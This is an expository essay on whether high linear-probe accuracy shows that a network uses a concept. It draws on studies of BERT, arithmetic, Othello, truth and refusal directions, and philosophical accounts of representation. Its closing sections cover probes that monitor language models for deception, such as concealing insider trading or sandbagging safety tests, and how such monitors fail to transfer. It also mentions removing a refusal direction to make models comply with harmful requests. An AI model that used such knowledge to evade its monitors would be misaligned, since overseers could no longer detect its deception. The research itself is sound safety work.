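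A lot of information is already in the input. The words "dog" and "dogs" have different vectors, so a probe can decode whether a noun is singular or plural before the first layer runs. Training tends not to remove this information in later layers if it does no harm.

A concept may also be decodable because it follows from another concept that the network uses, as the last digit of 23 × 17 follows from 3 × 7.

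Later token positions can attend to earlier ones, so an activation may also hold information that the model uses only several sentences later, or only if the prompt ends with a different question. A test with one question would miss that use. Finally, an earlier layer may have already used the information and passed on the result. The original copy would still be decodable, but altering it at that point would not affect the output.

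### Early evidence from language tasks

In 2021, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested whether networks encode only what their task requires. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which certain grammatical properties did not help with the answer. Probes could still decode these properties. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. In artificial tasks, probes decoded properties well above chance even when those properties were random noise.

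In the same year, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which erases a property and measures the damage to a model's predictions. If probe accuracy indicated how much a model uses a property, erasing the most decodable properties should do the most damage. Tiwari and colleagues summarise the result as showing that probe accuracy need not correlate with a property's importance for the task. Elazar and colleagues erased properties with INLP, which can also damage correlated information, so the size of the effect for any one property is uncertain.

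A later experiment on BERT compared decodability and use word by word. Klafka and Ettinger (2020) had found that probes could decode whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural from BERT's final activation on any word in the sentence. In *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček (2023) tested which words' activations BERT uses to choose a verb. They generated 6,000 sentences with the same structure, such as "This short boy definitely admires the firefighter", and trained a separate linear probe for each word and layer. In the later layers, accuracy was high for every word, including "firefighter", whose form doesn't depend on the number of boys.

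They then hid the verb, asked BERT to fill it in, and altered the activation on one word at a time. One method replaced the activation with the one for the same word in the sentence about "These short boys". The other reflected the activation across the probe's boundary:

$$h' = h - \frac{2\,(w \cdot h + b)}{w \cdot w}\,w.$$

This flips the sign of the probe's score but keeps its size, so the probe now predicts the other grammatical number. If BERT used the information on that word, it should start to prefer verbs of the wrong number. Before the change, it gave such verbs almost zero probability.

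Altering the adjective, the object or the object's article had no effect by either method. Replacing the activation at the subject, "This" or the hidden verb had a strong effect. Altering the adverb had a small effect in layers 9 and 10, where the probability of a wrong verb rose to about 5 per cent. The subject mattered in early layers and the verb in later ones, as we would expect if BERT moves the number from the subject to the verb. The subject's number could still be decoded from the subject after BERT had stopped using it there.

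The two methods gave different results for the subject. Replacing the subject's activation changed BERT's choice of verb, but reflecting it had almost no effect. Hanna and colleagues suggest that BERT encodes number in that activation differently from the way the probe found, or that reflection works badly when a subject consists of several tokens. A researcher who had tried only reflection might have concluded that BERT doesn't use the subject's number when choosing a verb.

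No other measure of the probes identified the words that mattered. Code length, which Voita and Titov proposed, separated the words in early layers, but only because the forms of some words reveal their grammatical number. It didn't distinguish the hidden verb, which BERT uses, from words that BERT doesn't use. Smaller versions of the models, which might have had less room for useless information, also encoded the number on words where they didn't use it. But because the experiment altered one word at a time, it could have missed a copy of the number that BERT uses only as a backup.

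### Four tests on arithmetic

Kumar and colleagues tested decodability and use on a much larger scale, in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. Their unit of analysis, a "cell", is one combination of model, task, layer, concept and way of preparing the activations. One cell might be the last digit of a multiplication answer in layer 16 of Llama, with the activations unchanged. Of the other two preparations, one removed the direction for the answer's token and the other rescaled all activations to the same length. With 3 models, 5 layers and 108 concepts across two tasks, there were 1,620 cells for each preparation. They took every activation from the equals sign at the end of a problem and used only problems that the model answered correctly.

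Eighty-nine per cent of the cells were decodable without any special preparation. The next test was whether the activations formed a particular shape, such as a circle with the ten possible last digits spaced evenly around it and 9 next to 0.

Kumar and colleagues then checked whether the shape belonged to the concept or came from a related one. They removed the related concepts from the activations and fitted the shapes again. If the evidence for the shape grew stronger, they classified the shape as "owned" by the concept, and otherwise as inherited. Of the 1,330 cells they classified, 81 per cent had inherited shapes. These included all 30 cells for the last digit of a product, as expected.

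The test for use replaced the part of each activation that lay in the shape's directions with its average. A cell counted as causally active if this changed the right answer's score by at least 0.5 more than replacing random directions did. Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed all four tests.

This count depends on which related concepts the authors listed in advance, and it is not the number of cells where the model uses the concept. About 42 per cent of the cells were causally active, and the share was almost the same whether the shape was owned or inherited. Of the 253 cells that owned their shapes, 103 were causally active, but most of these failed the strictest test of shape. Where a shape was inherited, its effect may come from the related concept.

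The effect of replacing everything a probe could use depended heavily on the layer. In layer 4, the replacement changed accuracy by less than two percentage points for the main concepts. In most combinations of model and task, the effects were largest in the middle layer. The early information at the equals sign was probably unnecessary because later layers could still get the two numbers from the positions where those numbers appeared.

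### High scores without the expected effect

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a more extreme contrast between layers in Chameleon-7B, a model that processes both text and images. The researchers gave the model written questions about navigation (where a series of steps and turns would lead) and logic (the value of a logical expression). A linear probe could tell the two kinds of question apart with 100 per cent accuracy in all 32 layers. The researchers also removed a direction that separates the model's representations of text from those of images. Removing it in layer 5 lowered the model's accuracy on navigation by 27.6 percentage points and raised its accuracy on logic by 5.6. Removing it in layer 20 changed accuracy on navigation by less than one point.

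These results conflict less than they seem to, because the probe and the intervention tested different things. The paper notes that the probe could succeed simply by detecting words such as "left" or "True". It is also unclear what the model lost. Both tasks have two possible answers, yet the unaltered model was right on only about 41 per cent of the navigation questions. Removing spatial information should have left it guessing, with about 50 per cent accuracy, but its accuracy fell to about 14 per cent. The intervention may have affected how the model gave its answers as well as how it followed the directions.

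A better comparison in the same study used one direction for both probing and removal. In BAGEL, another model for text and images, a probe given only the position along that direction reached 73 per cent accuracy, clearly more than with random directions. But removing the direction did not harm the spatial task more than the logical one.

In some cases, altering a decodable feature has an effect opposite to the expected one. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Early in training, models in the Pythia family prefer the wrong name, "John". After 2,000 training steps, the version with 160 million parameters chose the right name over the wrong one only 31.7 per cent of the time. The researchers replaced its activations on the second "John" and measured the score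 for "Mary" minus the score for "John":

| Replacement on the second "John" | After 2,000 steps | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.75 | 3.79 |
| Activations from a prompt with another name there | 0.20 | −0.33 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0.17 | −0.34 |

Something in those activations was therefore causing the model to make errors early in training, although the fully trained model depended on them. An obvious possible cause was information that the name is a duplicate. The researchers found a direction for duplication, but removing more of it lowered accuracy from 31.7 to 23.0 per cent.

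Dahiya and Blondin had more success with attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention module. They selected a set of heads that seemed to harm performance and replaced their outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name. This raised the difference in scores by 0.80. When they changed the name that these heads received from the first "John", the heads promoted the new name instead. The error therefore came at least partly from copying a name, and the decodability of the duplication was a poor guide to the cause.

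*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model usually chose the wrong name when the object being given was "the keys". A sparse autoencoder feature that apparently stands for cryptographic keys was strongly active on these prompts, which suggested that the model had confused two meanings of the word. But removing the feature from all 45 prompts slightly lowered accuracy. The feature may have marked the failures without causing them, or it may have been one of several causes. It was the best marker of failure in only one of the study's random samples, although the failures occurred in all of them.

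### Decodability and use during training

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for a delay between when a network learns to encode a concept and when it learns to use it. The study compared eight points in the training of six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At the first point, after 1,000 steps, probes already had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model, but the models' own answers were much worse. For the largest model, the AUROC of the answer scores rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over training.

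Xun then added a vector of length 1 along the probe's weights and compared its effect on the right answer's score with the effects of random vectors. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, its effect was within two standard deviations of the random vectors' effects. It helped significantly in one case and hurt significantly in four, all within the first 2,000 steps. Chance would put about two of 48 results outside that range, so the four harmful results are weak evidence that steering does harm early in training.

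The experiment shows that the probes' weights were poor directions for steering, but it is less informative about whether the models used the concept, since a filter can differ greatly from the pattern. The relative size of the push also changed during training. In the largest model, the typical component of an activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so a push of length 1 was about 26 times the typical component at the start and less than half of it at the end. Xun reports that other strengths had no effect either. A repetition on OLMo-2 supported the result only weakly by Xun's predefined rule.

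A second study seems to find the opposite order. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how sensitive a model's prediction loss was to the directions that a probe used. They computed $\pi$, the share of the squared gradient of the loss that lay in those directions. If a probe uses $k$ directions out of $d$, random directions would have a share of $k/d$ on average, so their measure is

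$$\log_2 \frac{\pi_{\text{real}}}{k/d} - \log_2 \frac{\pi_{\text{control}}}{k/d},$$

where the control is a probe trained on random labels for each word, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. A value of 1 means that the real probe's directions have twice the share of the control's, if both use the same number of directions.

The researchers applied this method to 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of names, at 19 points in training. The first clear peak in sensitivity came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 in Pythia-1B. For many concepts, sensitivity then fell while probes remained accurate.

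The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Most of the early peaks for categories such as parts of speech came between 64 and 1,000 steps, before or around the first point Xun examined. The studies also measured different things. A network's loss may be sensitive to a direction even if the concept hardly changes the activations along it, in which case the network would make little use of the concept. Together, the studies give good reason not to use probe scores to date when a network starts or stops using a concept.

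### Information that is missing from the answer

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) compared the accuracy of probes on fully trained models with the accuracy of the models' own answers. They used questions about imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, probes recovered the answer that followed from the prompt at least 96.9 per cent of the time, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35 to 53 per cent of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the right answer but often fail to express it.

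Their interventions on Qwen2.5-7B gave mixed results. They built a direction from pairs of questions with opposite answers and removed it from the activations in layer 27. Across 30 pairs, this reduced the difference between the model's predictions for the two questions by 96 per cent. Removing a similar direction built from nonsense questions reduced it by 32 per cent, and removing a random direction had almost no effect. But moving activations along the original direction by up to two standard deviations changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

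They also took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the whole activation at layer 27 with one from a matched commonsense question. This corrected 57 per cent of the answers. But Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers, so an activation at layer 27 already contains most of what determines the next token. The replacement may have just copied over the other question's answer, which would not show that the model already contained the right answer but did not output it.

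Changing the answer format gives better evidence that the information was available. In a separate comparison, Qwen2.5-7B was right 26 per cent of the time when asked whether one thing caused another, but 99 per cent of the time when it had to choose between two arrows labelled A and B. If it used the same information in both cases, a test with only yes-or-no questions would have wrongly suggested that the model never uses it.

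The gap between probe and answer on Ding and Zhang's original questions is large, but part of it may arise because the probe detects something easier than the direction of a cause. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their original label was partly confounded with the format of the question. They also built six stricter sets of 24 questions to separate direct causes from mere correlations and common causes. The probe and Qwen2.5-14B's yes-or-no answers were always right on these, so there was no gap. Probes averaged only 67 per cent accuracy on new wordings.

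### Interventions that worked as predicted

One of the clearest positive results comes from a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its input was only a list of earlier moves, but probes could decode which squares were occupied and by whom. The researchers altered the activations until the probes decoded a different board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the new board, even for boards that could not occur in a real game. This is strong evidence that the model uses the decoded board, because a network that was only disrupted would be unlikely to produce the specific set of legal moves that each altered board implies.

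The first successful probes were nonlinear, and linear ones did much worse. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes worked well if the labels marked each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. Adding vectors along the probes' directions also changed the predicted moves as expected. The network had been using a concept that a linear probe could decode, but the original researchers' labels didn't match it.

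In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark altered the activations for true and false statements and got language models to answer as if false statements were true and true ones false. Directions computed from differences of means had a larger effect than directions from logistic regression, although both classified statements about equally well. Tiwari and colleagues found that removing a truth direction also had a real effect but left most answers unchanged.

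Arditi and colleagues did a similar experiment on refusal in 2024. They computed differences between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests, and chose among the resulting directions by testing their effects. Removing the chosen direction made chat models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. General damage to the models is unlikely to explain both results.

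A probe can find a direction that affects refusal without finding the most effective one. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared a probe's direction with a single sparse autoencoder feature in a small model. Adding either one made the model begin with a refusal, although the two directions were almost perpendicular. The feature had its full effect when the added vector was 0.46 times the average length of an activation, while the probe's direction required a vector roughly twice as long. A third direction, optimised for its effect on the output, required the shortest vector and was close to the feature's direction.

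In one positive case, Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed in 2025 that language models represent numbers on a helix, which advances along a line as numbers grow while repeating a cycle for features such as the last digit. They supported this with activation patching. Kumar and colleagues later studied the same three models in more detail. In 338 cells, they found strong evidence for one exact shape, which was always either a helix whose radius changes with the number or a combination of two circles.

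Those shapes also mattered for the models' answers. When the researchers replaced the activations' values along a shape's directions (at most five) with their average, accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points on average. It fell by 12.6 points when they did the same for all the directions a probe used, typically nine. On addition, replacing the values along the shape's directions lowered accuracy by 15 points in GPT-J but only 2 in Llama. The experiment supports the claim that models use information arranged in these shapes, but the researchers did not move activations along a shape from one number to another, which would have tested the geometry more directly.

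### What distinguishes the concepts that networks use?

Probe accuracy does not distinguish the failed interventions from the successful ones, since it was close to perfect in many of both. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found the same thing within a single model, Gemma-2-2B. A logistic regression probe was more than 93 per cent accurate in every layer, yet steering in the early layers had no effect.

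Billa proposes a different predictor of steering success, based on the logit lens. This technique takes an activation from an intermediate layer and converts it into next-token scores, using the step the model normally applies to its last activation. If the right answer gets the highest score, the information is already in a form that directly affects the output. Billa measured how often the right answer scored highest for 24 pairs of categories in five models. The highest rate across layers predicted how well steering with a difference of means would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

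The predictor was also useful for choosing which layer to steer. Steering Gemma-2-2B at layer 22 changed its completion of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France". The same method had no effect at layer 13, where the logit lens could not recover the answer.

This result is promising, but part of the correlation comes from concepts that the logit lens could not find and steering could not change. Without these concepts, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models. The logit lens and the steering test also measure much the same thing, since both concern the probability of the next token. A network can use a concept long before the logit lens can read it as a next-token prediction. For example, a network has to do further computation to turn an Othello board into a list of legal moves, and refusal directions can work in the middle layers. A good result on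 the logit lens is therefore a reason to expect steering to work, but a bad one is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept.

The task and where the intervention is made probably matter more. A model needs some information about the board to choose legal Othello moves reliably, and some information about whether statements are true to judge them reliably. But BERT can choose the right verb without a copy of the subject's grammatical number in its representation of "firefighter". Researchers can often tell in advance whether a task requires a concept, but it is harder to tell which of several copies the network uses.

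Some of the difference may also come from how researchers choose directions. Marks and Tegmark had more success with differences of means than with probe weights, and Arditi and colleagues selected their direction partly by its effect on refusals. Xun used probe weights and found almost no effect. Selecting directions by their effects is a sensible way to find one that works, but the successes it produces are a poor guide to how often networks use decodable concepts. Kumar and colleagues' figure of 42 per cent is less affected by selection because they listed their concepts in advance, but it depends on their choice of threshold and covers only arithmetic at one token position. The successful and unsuccessful experiments differ in task, model, direction and intervention strength, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

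## How much should high probe accuracy count, and when does use not matter?

High probe accuracy can be evidence that a network uses a concept, but it isn't proof. The strength of this evidence depends largely on how often probes succeed on concepts the network doesn't use. If probes can decode nearly every concept researchers try, another success adds little evidence of use.

### How far a successful probe can raise the probability of use

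Write $U$ for the claim that the network uses a concept at some place, and $D$ for the finding that a probe can decode it there. Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(U \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(D)} \le \frac{P(U)}{P(D)},$$

because $P(D \mid U)$ can't exceed 1. In the arithmetic study by Kumar and colleagues, 89 per cent of the candidates were decodable. At that rate, decodability can multiply the probability of use by at most $1/0.89$, or about 1.12. A researcher who starts at 20 per cent can therefore end no higher than 22.5 per cent.

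The 89 per cent comes from one study, whose test of decodability compared average activations with chance and did not require a particular held-out accuracy. With thousands of problems, small differences can pass this test. The study's list of concepts also consisted of quantities from written arithmetic and simple properties such as parity, and a list of less relevant concepts might have had a lower rate. The 12 per cent therefore applies to decodability in a weak sense, for concepts that were already good candidates.

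Rarer results can be stronger evidence that a network uses a concept. The table compares three results, each starting from a 20 per cent probability of use. All the numbers except the 89 per cent are invented.

| Result | Used concepts with this result | Unused concepts with it | All concepts with it | Highest possible probability of use | Actual probability of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | 100% | 86% | 89% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
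| Accuracy far above a random-weight network | 60% | 22.5% | 30% | 67% | 40% |
| A rare result unrelated to use | 5% | 5% | 5% | 100% | 20% |

A result's rarity only raises the highest probability of use that it could support. The probability rises only if the result is more common among used concepts than among unused ones. In the last row, the result is equally common in both groups, so the probability stays at 20 per cent.

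Suppose the probe in the second row is also more accurate when the model answers correctly, and that this happens for half of used concepts and a fifth of unused ones. The probability that the network uses the concept then rises from 40 to 62.5 per cent, provided the two results are independent among used concepts and among unused ones. If they are not, the second result may add less.

The level of accuracy may matter in the same way. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports the effects of removing directions that predict whether a model will abandon its answer, in three models. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, even though the 0.632 score was statistically significant. Removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced changes of answer by 4.8 percentage points. This fits the idea that a probe score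 that is merely significant is weak evidence, but three models are too few to establish a threshold. Probes with nearly perfect accuracy have also found directions that had no effect, as in the early layers where Billa tried steering.

Interventions can estimate the probability of use more directly. Among the core concepts in Kumar and colleagues' study, 337 cells passed the test for decodability, and 46 per cent of these counted as causally active. The share fell to 20 per cent when they required an effect twice as large, so the estimate depended heavily on how large an effect counts as use.

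### The best case for probes

The best argument for taking probes seriously applies to concepts that a linear probe can decode only after several layers of processing. Training rewards a network only for its predictions, so if the network has learned to represent a concept in a form the next layer could read in one step, a natural explanation is that later layers do read it. The argument is weaker for concepts that a probe can already decode from individual words. In either case, the representation could still be a by-product of some other computation.

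The architecture may also favour linear encoding. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, start from the fact that some of the connections in a transformer are linear. One is the last step, which turns the final activation into scores for the next token. Another is the step in which attention copies information from one position to another, once it has decided where to look. Write $W$ for the matrix of such a connection. They consider features for which some fixed weights $\phi$ recover the feature's value $f$ from the output of $W$ in every context $c$:

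$$\phi^\top W h(c) = g(f(c)).$$

The function $g$ only assigns a number to each value. If we set $w = W^\top \phi$, the left side becomes $w \cdot h(c)$. Two contexts with the same value of the feature must then satisfy

$$w \cdot \big(h(c_1) - h(c_2)\big) = 0,$$

so their activations can differ only at right angles to $w$. The same direction therefore recovers the feature in every context. In this sense, anything that the network communicates through a linear connection must have a linear encoding.

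The theorem is correct, but it assumes that a linear rule can recover the features, which is close to its conclusion. It also requires only that suitable weights $\phi$ exist, not that any part of the network applies them, so an unused feature can meet the condition as easily as a used one.

Saurez and colleagues' experiments with words provide better support for probes. They took the activation for a class name such as "France", subtracted the average over all the class names, and used the result as a direction for the concept. They then classified descriptions that did not contain the name, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In LLaMA3-8B, this was right 83 per cent of the time for five countries and 84 per cent for six classes of animal. These scores come from the best attention head for each task, so they are somewhat inflated, and in GPT-2 Small the same method was right only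 38 and 25 per cent of the time. But the method used no labelled descriptions, so it could not have learned the concept from them. The larger model must have encoded the name and the descriptions similarly.

### Can a network use a concept that a linear probe cannot decode?

A network can use a concept that a linear probe can't decode, although researchers often assume that decodability is necessary for use, even if it isn't sufficient. The assumption is true if "decodable" means that some classifier, linear or not, could recover the concept, because the output can't depend on information that the activations lack.

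Take activations of two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and let the concept be whether they are equal. The average activation is $(0, 0)$ in both classes, so by the theorem behind LEACE no linear probe can improve on a constant guess. Yet two ordinary units in the next layer can compute

$$\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) + \max(0,\, -x_1 - x_2),$$

which is 2 when the numbers are equal and 0 when they differ. The output can therefore follow the concept perfectly.

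Someone could object that this network uses the two numbers, and that the concept only appears in the next layer. The Othello model shows why the objection matters. At first, the model seemed to use the board and encode it nonlinearly. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the original paper about the model, reported that nonlinear probes had error rates of about 26 per cent on a network with random weights, almost no better than linear probes. So the nonlinear probes had not simply worked out the board by themselves. But a disc's colour follows from whether it belongs to the current player and whose turn it is, just as "equal" follows from $x_1$ and $x_2$. This explains why linear probes worked once the labels marked whether each disc belonged to the current player.

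Changing the labels may not always make a linear probe succeed. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 96, and replaced the usual linear output step with an MLP. In some runs the network got about 95 per cent of answers right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20 per cent. In others the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded. A nonlinear output step therefore allows a nonlinear encoding but doesn't require one. Even the failed probe did far better than the 1 per cent expected from guessing, so the answer was still decodable in the usual sense. Saurez and colleagues add that their theorem may not cover how attention weights different positions, because that step is nonlinear.

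Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a similar mismatch in a vision transformer trained to count up to ten shapes. The model divides an image into small patches, each with its own activation, and reads its answer from one extra token. One test used an image of two shapes and a second image with only one of them. Huang and Chang copied the shared shape's activation from the two-shape image to the same place in the one-shape image. Although the shape was identical in both images, copying its activation in the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2. Linear probes could not read the count accurately from these middle-layer activations. They could read it with more than 90 per cent accuracy in the final layers, where copying the activations had no effect.

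The low accuracy in the middle layers could have causes other than a nonlinear encoding. The probes may have had too little training data, since they were trained on only about 750 images and each activation has 768 numbers. The shapes' activations may also encode something cruder than the count. When Huang and Chang copied one shape's activation from a four-shape image into a one-shape image, the answer rose to 2 and never to 4. A probe for "other shapes are present" might therefore have been more accurate than the probe for the exact number. The experiment is good evidence that a model can depend strongly on activations even when a probe predicts the named concept from them poorly, but it is not good evidence that the model used a concept with no linear trace.

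Suppose, as before, that the network uses 20 per cent of concepts and that linear probes can decode 89 per cent of all concepts, but that they can decode 95 per cent of the used ones. A successful probe then raises the probability of use from 20 to only 21 per cent, while a failed probe lowers it to 9 per cent. When most concepts are decodable, a failed probe is the more informative result, though it doesn't rule out use.

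Nonlinear probes would miss fewer concepts than linear ones, but they can also learn more on their own. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* gives the example of sentence structure, which a well-known probe detects using squared distances between activations.

### What philosophers require of a representation

Many papers conclude from a successful probe that the network "represents" a concept. Whether that follows depends on what a representation is. On some philosophical theories, representing something just means carrying information about it, as smoke does about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that probes bear directly on representation if such a theory is right. But such a theory requires very little for representation. Even the prompt would represent the concept, since it carries at least as much information about the label as the activations do.

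Most accounts ask for more. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for when a set of activations represents a property:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** An activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

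Harding includes the last criterion because she wants representations to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might explain that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explains the error only if some internal state can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun, and the rest of the network then treats the word as a verb.

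A successful probe addresses only the first criterion. To test the second, use, Harding proposes a selective form of erasure. Because we don't know how the later layers read the information, Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the ways those layers might read it, and requires the intervention to make every plausible probe less certain. Probes can therefore help test for use, but the result depends on which probes count as plausible, which Harding leaves open.

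Harding gives probes more credit on the first criterion than the evidence on confounds supports. Some philosophers require that a correlation hold for a single underlying reason, and Harding takes a probe's success on unseen examples as a sign that it does. But a probe that reads the format of a prompt also succeeds on unseen examples with the same formats, so the single reason may be the format rather than the concept.

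*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops one of the three criteria, misrepresentation, on the grounds that representing and misrepresenting do not explain success and failure by themselves. Unlike Harding, it also does not tie representation to a particular task. Harding describes the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as strict conditions.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The state should be accurate on questions where we expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that rephrasing a sentence doesn't change the belief and negating it reverses the belief. It should be uniform, so that the same method reads beliefs about cities and about numbers. And the model should use it the way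 beliefs are used.

They argue that accuracy alone can't identify a belief. Researchers can only test accuracy on settled facts, and for those, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most people in the West. In earlier work, the same two philosophers found that probes more than 80 per cent accurate on common facts fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when the dataset included negated statements, even after some training on other negations. We can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer should not accept both that it is and that it isn't.

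| Standard | What would test it | Does held-out accuracy address it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information, or accuracy | A probe on new examples | Yes |
| Coherence | The same probe on negations, paraphrases and combinations of statements | Only if the test set includes them |
| Uniformity | The same probe on other subjects | Only if the test set includes them |
| Use | Changing the activations and observing the output | No |
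| Possible misrepresentation | Finding wrong encodings that lead to matching mistakes | No |

It is harder to test whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses a grammatical concept. If we change a subject from singular to plural, we know which verb form should follow. What a model does with a belief also depends on its other beliefs and its goals, since a liar and an honest speaker with the same belief may say opposite things. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for effects on advice. If someone altered a model's encoding of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommended a newspaper for a walk in the rain, that would be evidence that the model uses the encoding.

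### When prediction is enough

Whether a network uses a concept matters if the aim is to explain how the network works. Haufe and colleagues contrast two people who might train a classifier on brain recordings. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where a function originates. An engineer building a brain-computer interface to help a paralysed patient communicate mainly needs accurate decoding, so the interface can rely on any signal that reveals the patient's intention, even a side effect.

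A probe can help flag deceptive or harmful output whether or not the model uses the probed direction. If its score reliably rises when a model deceives someone, a developer can have a person check those responses. A probe may even be useful because the model's output doesn't reflect the information the probe reads. In Ding and Zhang's experiments, models often gave wrong yes-or-no answers to questions about causes. A probe trained on one dataset of such questions still scored between 0.84 and 0.91 on another dataset that used nonsense words, so it was a better guide to the right answer than the model's output.

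A monitor has to work in situations that its training data did not cover. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported promising results on this in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They trained a logistic regression probe on a model's activations for simple factual statements, which followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) says that the probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on much more complicated deception, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety tests. The probe also sometimes flagged completely honest responses.

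Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same instructions on a different model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten deception datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.984. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So the information was present in almost every case, and ordinary held-out accuracy would not have shown how badly the original probe would transfer.

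The lowest score came from a dataset in which models are under pressure to lie about facts they know. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and admits that the company knew about a software fault. The probe flagged this honest answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to the model telling the truth when its role calls for a lie.

They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token positions. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5 per cent. They conclude that the probes detect several kinds of intent to deceive, and recommend a separate probe for each kind that an organisation is worried about. But the results could look the same if each probe had learned features of its own instructions, as Noël found for evaluation awareness.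 Tests on artificial data for 16 types of deception give some support to their conclusion, because the probe trained for a type beat the original probe in 12 of them. The gains were less impressive on the ten real datasets, where a single probe chosen in advance raised the average to 0.721, and reaching 0.797 required picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results.

Transfer from one subject to another can give false reassurance. In *Rift* (2026), a lie detector for a small Qwen model was trained on 12 facts from one subject (geography, science or history) and scored perfectly on the other two. But the prompts used the same template for lying in every subject, and the paper warns that the probe may have detected that template. Von Klinski and colleagues' stress test was harder because it also changed the circumstances of the lie, and most of the probes failed part of it.

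Good transfer may still not be enough if deception is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 95 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven is correct. That may be acceptable if a flag only leads to a second check, but not if it leads to an automatic penalty. AUROC doesn't show whether a probe is accurate enough for either purpose, because it measures how well the probe ranks responses, not how many errors it makes at a chosen threshold.

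### Does a causal link make a monitor more reliable?

There is a good argument that developers should care whether a model uses a concept even if they only want predictions. A confound predicts deception because of how someone built a dataset, so the connection can disappear in another dataset. If a model's deceptive answers depend on a direction in its activations, that connection comes from the model's weights, which stay the same when the prompts change.

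Some experiments show how a monitor without such a link could fail. When Palit and colleagues removed certain features, a probe's score fell but the next token stayed the same. If an unfamiliar prompt affected those features similarly, a monitor would miss behaviour that was still occurring. Tiwari and colleagues therefore recommend intervening on individual features to separate the causes of behaviour from signals that merely accompany it, although most of their evidence comes from a single truth probe.

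A signal can be a reliable sign of deception without causing it. The same internal process could produce both, and the model's weights would fix that connection just as they would fix a causal one. A causal link in one setting may not hold in another. If deception comes in several kinds, as Natarajan and colleagues think, a direction that contributes when a model lies under orders may play no part when the model conceals something to protect its role. Selecting directions by their effect on the output could also make a monitor worse. In Sadeghi and Becker's comparison, the best directions for steering were not the best detectors.

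Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, improved transfer without testing for use. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets, where its AUROCs were 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. They then split the training activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and looked for a subset that would transfer better. A search that used labels from the new datasets found sets of 8 to 15 components that raised the two lower scores by more than 0.2. The components with the largest weights in the original probe did not help.

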